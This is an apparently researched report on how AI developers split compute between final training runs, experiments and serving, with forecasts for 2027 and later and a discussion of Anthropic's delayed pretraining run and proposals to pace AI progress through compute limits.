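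Final runs also account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. If final runs achieved 40 per cent utilisation and other research 20 per cent, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would perform 18 per cent of the operations.

Denain and Wu expected bigger shares at companies behind the frontier, because these companies can learn from the leaders and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open.

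Serving users takes much of the remaining capacity. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. It separately estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on R&D compute that year, which leaves a little under half of the total for everything else. Demand is growing fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

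Because final runs take a small share of R&D compute, a developer could enlarge them without many more chips. If a final run takes 10 per cent of that compute, doubling it takes only a ninth of the compute used for other research. In Tadepalli's model of research, that would slow efficiency gains by about 5 per cent. The larger obstacles are probably the other demands for compute that a bigger run creates. If the developer uses the extra compute for a larger model, every user's request takes more compute to process, and a new recipe needs bigger experiments to show that it works at the new size.

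### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Forecasters disagree less about next year's chips than about how long the growth can last and how far better methods can replace it.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Assumption about efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trends page (November 2026) | Growth in compute, power and cost appears set to continue through 2030 | Better methods add to the growth in compute |
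| Epoch AI's analysis of developers' compute (May 2026) | The leading developers' capacity grows about fourfold in 2026, then may slow within a few years | Models keep improving even if the compute is fixed |
| Nesov (*Slowdown After 2028*) | The current pace ends by about 2029 without a transformative commercial success | Reasoning training may add little that pretraining hasn't supplied |
| Nesov (December 2026) | Anthropic's next large model takes about 1.5e27 FLOP | New pretraining methods are worth about three times the compute |
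| Kaplan (December 2026) | A developer might stay at the frontier without a run above 1e26 FLOP | AI keeps making research more productive |

Epoch AI's two forecasts are compatible if developers can keep enlarging their share of the world's chips until the end of the decade. At the growth rate in Epoch's example, they would run out of room to do so between 2029 and 2031, depending on how fast the world's capacity grows. Final training runs could grow for somewhat longer, since developers could also devote a larger part of their own capacity to them.

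Nesov expects growth in pretraining compute to slow so much that repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's figures give a similar date. Frontier training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If it now grew only because each dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute every year, another 10,000-fold rise would take 23 years. However, Nesov's forecast depends on AI revenue, and Anthropic's has since grown far faster than revenue ever does in most industries.

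Kaplan's forecast could hold without any shortage, because even a company with plenty of chips could choose small final training runs. Kaplan and Nesov could both be right about 2027, since one describes what a developer might need and the other describes what Anthropic will probably do.

### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic's next large pretraining run will be an early test of these projections. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the stored parameters), and he said that no incident had prompted it.

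In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that this will be a bigger model than Fable and will take about 1.5e27 FLOP to train. He had earlier expected 6e27 FLOP for a 2027 frontier model, but that figure was in 8-bit operations and the new one is in 16-bit. On chips that run twice as fast in 8-bit, the earlier figure is equivalent to 3e27 FLOP in 16-bit, so his guess has only halved.

A run of 1.5e27 FLOP would take about 430,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025 and has added many since, so it should have enough chips. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP, as in Nesov's example, the new model would take five times as much compute. With the threefold gain from new methods, this would be equivalent to 15 times as much compute with the old methods.

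If training compute grows fivefold a year, six weeks of growth is only a factor of 1.2. Amodei still called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips for post-training.

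*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a much stronger limit, on all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable. In its illustration, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in such research and 19 per cent in serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. Final training runs and experiments would then have to share at most 15 per cent of the company's compute, less than a quarter of their starting share.
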